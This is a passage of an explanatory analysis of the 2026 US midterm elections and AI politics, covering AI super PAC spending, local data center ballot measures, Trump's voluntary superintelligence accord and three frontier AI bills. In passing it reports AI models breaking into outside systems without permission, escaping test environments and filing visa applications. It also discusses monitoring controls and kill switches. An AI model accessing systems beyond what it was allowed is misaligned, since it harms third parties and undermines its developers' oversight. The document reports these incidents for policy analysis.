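Candidates who worried in September about becoming the next Bores had some reason to. Leading the Future still had $31.5 million in July, after transferring $20 million to affiliated groups, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

Sledge found in late October that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Observers he interviewed thought the groups had realized how unpopular AI had become. That month, even Sam Altman of OpenAI said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

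There may also have been a less dramatic reason. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes how cryptocurrency super PACs, which the AI groups took as a model, spread money among candidates nearly certain to win. This rewards friendly politicians cheaply and produces an impressive record. Fairshake, the largest of the crypto groups, won all 74 races in which it backed the favorite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

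AI super PACs of all kinds spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats during the election cycle. Much of their advertising can't have taught voters anything about AI, so the election is a poor test of what people think of it. For example, an ad for Chris Gober, a Republican running for Congress in Texas, called him a "MAGA warrior" and mentioned technology only as a way to defeat China, the Texas Tribune (2026) reported. The Republican arm of Leading the Future, an AI industry super PAC, spent about $372,000 on the ad.

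Groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican, for the Senate in South Carolina, the most the AI industry spent on any competitive general election. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline." Public First described the national results as a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation.

But Public First's Republicans did badly too. It had spent $960,000 on Rhett Marques in his Alabama primary. He lost in November to Shomari Figures, a Democrat, in a district that the state had redrawn to favor Republicans. In the closest races, most Republicans with support from either AI network lost. The candidates' party seems to have mattered more than AI policy, because if AI policy had decided these races, the candidates backed by the network that wanted stronger safeguards should have done better.

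In *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) counted $74.7 million from the two industries on the losing side of competitive races. More than $64 million of that was crypto money in Ohio's Senate race, so the total is good evidence that expensive advertising can fail, but it provides little evidence about AI.

### A data center ban in New York's 17th district

Colvin cited Cait Conley's rally as an example of a local race in which AI risk was absent. Conley promised to ban data centers. Her opponent, the Republican incumbent Mike Lawler, was one of the two sponsors of the Stop Rogue AI Act, the bill for voluntary guidelines on AI agents.

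Lawler, the Republican, had the more visible record on loss of control. Conley beat him, as WAMC's *Democrat Conley flips New York's 17th Congressional District* (2026) reported. Probably few voters had heard of Lawler's bill, and Conley differed from him in many other ways, so we can't conclude from the result that voters preferred a ban on data centers to a bill on AI agents.

Conley's promise was also easier to explain at a rally. People can picture a data center at the end of their road, and they know what banning it would mean. A candidate who wants to prevent an AI model from escaping its developer's control has to explain how that could happen and what a member of Congress could do about it.

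### Two candidates for slowing down in Michigan

Michigan's Senate race was the clearest exception to the silence. The Democrat, Abdul El-Sayed, called AI an existential risk at a town hall on 11 September and set out a long program. He wanted to:

- halt research on frontier models;
- create a new agency to regulate AI;
- turn AI companies into public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' profits;
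- ban the use of AI to deny medical care, to make hiring or firing decisions, or to fire a weapon.

The halt, by far the most drastic item, would have stopped development of the models that worried Coxon, but El-Sayed would have needed the rest of Congress to agree. The public benefit rule would have changed much less than it seems to, because Anthropic was already a public benefit corporation and OpenAI had turned its business into one in 2025, a status that did not prevent the July attack.

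The last item concerned decisions that people might deliberately hand over to a machine, not a loss of control over AI. A patient whose insurer uses software to refuse a treatment has a problem today, whatever happens with superintelligence. El-Sayed combined a fear about the future with complaints that voters could already recognize, much as Barack Obama had advised Democrats to do the day before.

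Mike Rogers, the Republican, answered Dario Amodei's essay in a post on X on 14 September. "I believe we must slow down development of AI," he wrote, so that the government and its partners could catch up and put "stricter protocols and guardrails in place." He did not say in the post how much development should slow, who would enforce the slowdown, or what the protocols would require. His position was close to Amodei's and far from Trump's, but it was less specific than El-Sayed's list of measures.

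El-Sayed won a close race. According to *Abdul El-Sayed beats Mike Rogers, becoming first Muslim senator, Fox News projects* (Mesa, 2026), Israel was at the center of the campaign. Two days before the vote, Haley Stevens, a Democratic congresswoman from Michigan, withdrew her support for El-Sayed and endorsed Rogers. Such a late dispute would make it hard to attribute the result to AI.

White noted that Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group, spent just over $1 million to support Rogers. In Kansas, the same group paid for an ad that promoted AI and warned that Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would try to regulate it. Rogers's call for a slowdown evidently didn't deter the group, perhaps because the alternative was a Democrat who wanted to stop frontier research.

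Neither candidate in Michigan sided with Trump in dismissing the danger of AI, so the result can't show whether that attitude is more popular than worrying about it. But it does show that a Democrat can call for a pause and still win a competitive state that Trump carried in 2024. Possible presidential candidates who had assumed a pause was too extreme to mention now have one example to the contrary.

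### A bad night for Republicans everywhere

Democrats won control of Congress, with gains so broad that the effect of any one issue is hard to isolate. They took Senate seats from Republicans in Texas, Iowa, Kansas and South Carolina. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), an article for the election encyclopedia Ballotpedia, reports that by 5 November Democrats had gained a net 262 state legislative seats, while Republicans had made no net gain in any chamber. Whatever helped Democrats in nearly every state, including states with no AI dispute, was probably national.

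In the AP's survey of midterm voters, about four in ten named the economy as the country's most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). That leaves about three in ten for all other issues, including immigration, healthcare and AI. The same survey found most voters exhausted and exasperated by Trump, PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026) reported.

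Jon Ossoff's campaign in Georgia is also a weak test of whether AI risk matters to voters, because even his September rally speech was mostly about other subjects, any of which could win or lose him votes.

The case that data centers mattered is stronger. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, argued that anger over them helped Democrats win. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown made them central to his Senate campaign and called his Republican opponent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers." Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, reported that 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data centers in an October poll by Bowling Green State University. Brown won even though crypto groups spent $64 million against him.

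Brown's position was popular, but Democrats also won Senate seats in several conservative states that year, so he might have won without it. A researcher could estimate the issue's effect by comparing Democrats who campaigned on data centers with similar Democrats who did not, to see whether the first group ran further ahead of the party's usual vote in their states. But candidates may have chosen the issue because their voters were already angry, in which case the comparison would overstate the issue's effect.

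### Forty-one votes on data centers

Ballot measures avoid some of this trouble because each covers one subject and carries no party label. CNBC counted 41 local measures in 10 states on 3 November and described them as various restrictions on data centers, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Bonatesta's breakdown shows that 13 of them would instead have favored data centers, and voters defeated all 13. Voters also approved 27 measures that limited data centers or expressed opposition to them.

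The only exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposal for extra reviews of certain developments, including data centers, though that is slightly different from voting for a data center.

The 27 successful measures varied widely in strength. Five were full bans and 12 were partial bans, some only on large data centers. Three towns in Maine approved six-month moratoriums. Nine of the 41 measures only expressed an opinion and had no legal force. Two of these passed in Illinois, and the other seven were among the 13 measures that voters defeated. More than half of the measures were in Ohio, and four of those concerned pieces of land in the town of Wilmington.

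These places were also not typical of the country. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that more than half of the measures began as citizen initiatives. People collect signatures where they expect a data center and oppose it, so a town with a measure on its ballot was probably hostile already. But exit polls suggest the hostility was widespread. *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) reports that big majorities of midterm voters opposed building data centers in their community.

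### Were people really voting about AI?

Bores told Colvin that people had local complaints about data centers but were also "channeling all of their concerns" about AI into the fight against them. If he is right, the 41 votes would be the closest America has come to a referendum on AI.

People gave mostly local reasons, and the complaints reported here would apply to any data center, whether or not it ran AI. Trapnell listed water, electricity, land, noise and pressure on the power grid. Jamil Davis, who organizes voters in northern Florida for the group Black Voters Matter, told Mahoney that utility bills and data centers came up "almost every time" he knocked on doors. Mahoney connected the votes to a much older struggle over who has to live beside polluting industry, and traced much of the current opposition to Memphis, where Black-led groups had challenged Elon Musk's xAI over pollution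 from its facility.

The wording of some measures also fits a local explanation, though it is weaker evidence than it looks. Grove City, Ohio, now requires voters' approval for any development that exceeds 50 acres, 20 megawatts of power or 500,000 gallons of water a day, and a factory with no AI in it could exceed those limits. But a town can regulate land and has no power over how OpenAI trains a model, so even someone terrified of superintelligence would have had to vote on limits like these.

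Some signs suggest that Bores was partly right. Betz (2026) reports in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* that voters were also worried about the economic impact of AI development. Semafor's *The year tech started losing* cites a newsletter by the journalist Astead Herndon on why the backlash surprised both parties. The explanation given is that people don't want to feel like "guinea pigs in an experiment." That complaint is about AI, or at least about the people who build it, and cheaper electricity would not resolve it.

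"All of their concerns" is still too strong. The wider worries in these accounts are about jobs and having no say, with little sign of fear that AI will escape human control. Pollsters could test Bores's claim fairly easily by asking opponents of a data center whether they would accept one that paid for its own power, used little water and made no noise. People who still said no would be objecting to something other than the building's effect on their town, and pollsters could then ask them what it was.

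## How far apart were the two sides after Trump's September accord?

Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six AI companies on 29 September 2026, eleven days after Colvin's article and fifteen days after he called the fear of an AI takeover a hoax. The companies promised several things Democrats had asked for, including outside audits. But the promises are voluntary, and leading Democrats wanted laws the government could enforce.

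### Four layers of controls

The signers were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Elon Musk of xAI and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop AI models, did not sign. Under the accord, companies that train and release frontier models should have:

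- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and how well it is aligned, during both training and release, including for cyber, biological and chemical dangers;
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who also assesses whether the controls work;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

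Companies should also make sure that their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways." Mascellino linked this wording to incidents at three of the signers. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models entered other organizations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed tests in which models reached beyond their test environments.

The accord's controls apply during training, an earlier stage than the voluntary reviews in Trump's June order. That order gave officials no authority to block a model, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The earlier controls are an improvement if companies follow the accord.

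Like the auditors in Illinois's SB 315, the outside auditor checks only whether a company's own controls work, so a company with modest controls could pass. The six companies also agreed to meet regularly to work out common standards, which means they are writing the rules auditors would measure them against.

The board committee may turn out to be the most useful part of the accord. On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). A safety team can do little if it reports only to executives who ignore it. Reporting to directors as well gives it a second chance to be heard, though the directors would have to be willing to overrule the executives.

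### How could Trump sign it after calling the warnings a hoax?

Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding" and that AI companies should police themselves. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, so the government can't fine a company for ignoring it. But the signers accepted that turning the measures into laws or regulations might eventually make sense.

Trump also called the accord "a form of protection" and compared it to a constitution, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times. This is consistent with his talk of a hoax only if he was referring to different dangers. His September posts were about an AI takeover, while the accord deals with more immediate dangers, such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. Trump could therefore sign it without accepting any prediction of extinction.

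But a model that hacks into a system against its developer's wishes is a small example of loss of control. Trump had signed a document that sets out four layers of checks for this problem. That is hard to reconcile with his claim in Ireland on 13 September, the day after Amodei published his essay, that people were "bringing up things that won't happen."

Anthropic, one of the signers, was telling investors something much closer to the warnings Trump had mocked. In the leaked prospectus for its stock market listing, the company warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity," Basu reported. Companies list even remote risks in these documents, partly to avoid lawsuits, so the warning doesn't show how likely Anthropic thought a catastrophe was.

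Trump also had political reasons to sign an accord that month. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from 17 to 20 September, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development. The midterms were five weeks away. Some of the biggest individual donations that MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump political committee, received in 2025 came from people who run AI companies or invest in them. Brockman and his wife gave it $25 million. A voluntary accord let Trump respond to worried voters while asking little of these donors.

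The signers disagreed about what they had achieved. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start," while David Sacks, Trump's adviser, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership.

### The task force and its deadlines

On 4 October Trump announced an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). It had 120 days to report on the technology's risks and opportunities, making the report due around February 2027. Its purposes included preventing "overregulation," according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026).

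The task force soon took its first "action." *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reported that it was responding to visa applications submitted, according to a State Department spokesman, by a model that Anthropic was testing. The task force told AI labs to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated," according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). This was much sterner than Trump's talk of self-policing.

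The accord had set no dates. On 3 December, after meeting the task force, the six companies agreed that by 31 December they would form their internal safety teams, hire outside auditors and announce a roadmap for their technical controls. They would have minimum internal standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges were still voluntary and that the auditors had no deadline for finishing their work.

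A company could therefore meet every deadline without completing an audit. The auditors would start up to a month before the minimum standards were due, so at first they might have little to check. The promise about boards is even weaker, because the White House said only that the companies "will aim to" have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

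Public promises with dates can still have some legal effect. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and has done so to companies that broke their privacy promises. It might try the same with a company that advertised an audit and never had one, though that would depend partly on the administration, which had chosen to rely on the companies' cooperation.

### Promises or laws?

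Two weeks before the accord, Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, argued against self-policing in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026). He wrote that Congress had already failed by letting technology companies regulate themselves on social media. He liked the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies but wanted a law requiring them at every company. Microsoft and Amazon's absence from the accord supports his point.

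Newsom made a similar complaint in November, when he accused Trump of letting the fox guard the henhouse. The accord falls short of what Shapiro and Ossoff had called for before it existed. Shapiro wanted the federal government to write and enforce rules, not leave the process to industry leaders. Ossoff wanted government inspectors in the labs, but the accord relies on auditors the companies hire. Pritzker's article asking for a national law like the one in Illinois came out the day after the signing.

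A week later, Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published six principles for laws and executive action on catastrophic risks and other harms in *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026). *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that she called for "constant oversight" of frontier models by both the government and independent experts. She is in line to chair the committee after the midterms, which would give her views more weight.

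The accord also does nothing for workers who lose their jobs to AI, the subject of Mark Kelly's bill. In October, Ruben Gallego proposed a public jobs program for these workers, modeled on the New Deal. By 10 November, Democrats were preparing bills for the new Congress on independent testing, consumer protection, company liability and data centers, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026).

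### Three bills in Congress

By 4 December there were three main proposals in Congress for regulating frontier AI, none of which had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

The oldest bill is the FRONTIER Act. Representatives Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the first version in July. It defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations (Rep. Trahan's office, 2026), ten times the threshold in the Sanders-Casar bill. It also had a provision to override some state laws. Scott Peters, a California Democrat, praised its "clear, uniform" standards in a statement from Rep. Obernolte's office, but many other Democrats considered the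 bill unacceptable because of the override. Party leaders also resented Trahan for bypassing them.

Trahan's revised version, released in November, sets a federal minimum that states can exceed. It also adds AI that improves itself to the bill's list of catastrophic risks, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Obernolte has not formally joined the new version, though Trahan said they were still talking. The bill has no binding federal safety standards, which could make its power to block models harder to use. A company might argue in court that it could not have known what the government would consider too dangerous.

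Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, the day the White House announced its deadlines, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The act would create a licensing system requiring companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues thought this would in effect formalize what the Trump administration was already doing. The comparison is surprising because the June reviews are voluntary, but the government had also temporarily banned one of Anthropic's models. With licensing, companies would at least know in advance that they needed permission.

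Hashim and colleagues considered the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy released it as a discussion draft. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government safety standards.

| | September accord | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
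|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines models or controls? | Auditors the company hires | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators |
| Is compliance compulsory? | No | Yes, but with no binding federal safety standards | Yes, through licensing | Yes, with government safety standards |
| Can the government block a release? | No | Yes | Yes, companies need approval first | Yes |
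| Who is liable for harm? | No new rule | Trahan has a separate liability bill | No special rule reported | Developers, for unintended actions against third parties |
| What happens to state laws? | No change | Stronger laws remain | Stronger laws remain | Stronger laws remain |

The liability rule in the SAFE AI Act closely fits the July attack. OpenAI did not intend its models to break into Hugging Face, but under this rule that would be no defense. Companies would have a financial reason to prevent such accidents even when no evaluator was watching. Testing alone might not have helped, because the attack began during a test. Government evaluators would have to secure their own test environments.

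The draft would also let the government require companies to keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and to maintain "meaningful human oversight" of their work. Hashim and colleagues concluded that officials could use this provision to ban fully automated AI research. Because the oversight must be "meaningful," a company might not be able to comply by keeping one person nominally in charge.

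The bill's main weakness is that most of its measures would take 18 months to start, although the commerce secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately. Even if the bill became law in January 2027, those measures would not apply until July 2028. Some people in the field thought AI could be training its own more powerful successors by the summer of 2027.

All three proposals would also have to start again in the Congress that meets in January. Democrats will control both chambers, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump could veto anything that passes.

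### Republicans who wanted more than the accord

Some Republicans had already gone further than Trump. On the day he called the warnings a hoax, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). This was probably the bill that Hashim and Irwin attributed to John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. In October, the negotiators still seemed far from a deal.

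A kill switch also had support in both parties. In July, Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, sponsored a bipartisan bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network supported the bill, arguing in a statement on Lieu's website that "brakes are the reason cars go fast." In October, Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said he supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue." He will lose the chairmanship in January, but Democrats will still need votes from Republicans like him.

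Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida disagreed with Trump mainly about whether states should regulate AI. DeSantis was one of the most vocal Republican supporters of state regulation, while Trump's Justice Department had a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas was more cautious, writing in December that Republicans who wanted to win in 2028 should answer voters' worries with safeguards that still let America move fast.

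These Republicans did not give any bill a majority. Maloy was the only one of them backing any of the three main proposals in December. Mike Rogers and Mike Lawler, who had taken up AI safety in September, lost their races in November.

### What was left to argue about

By December, the White House and leading Democrats agreed that frontier developers should monitor their models, have outsiders check their work and stop AI agents from breaking into other people's systems. Trump's September posts showed little sign of this agreement. The two sides still disagreed about whether a company should be free to refuse these measures, and whether the government should be able to stop a release when the company thinks its model is safe. Different wording would not resolve this disagreement, because a voluntary system depends most on the companies least willing to cooperate.

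The other serious dispute was over state laws, and it also divided Democrats. Companies would find one national set of rules easier to follow than fifty, but a weak federal law that overrode California's and Illinois's could leave the public with less protection than it has now. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who favors light regulation, said there would be no compromise unless Cantwell was willing to override state laws on frontier models. All three main bills would leave those laws in place, which Hashim and colleagues called a remarkable shift. Democrats may have to let federal law override some of them to win Republican votes.

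The dispute over the word "hoax" mattered less for policy, because people can support audits without believing AI will cause human extinction. Shapiro, for example, had asked for outside oversight without predicting disaster.

Trump added to the confusion over terms on the day he signed the accord, when he ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence." The order did not change the legal definition of AI, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter. The new term sounds the same as the "superintelligence" Sanders wanted to ban, but as the administration uses it, it also covers the AI tool that helps people find services on America.gov.
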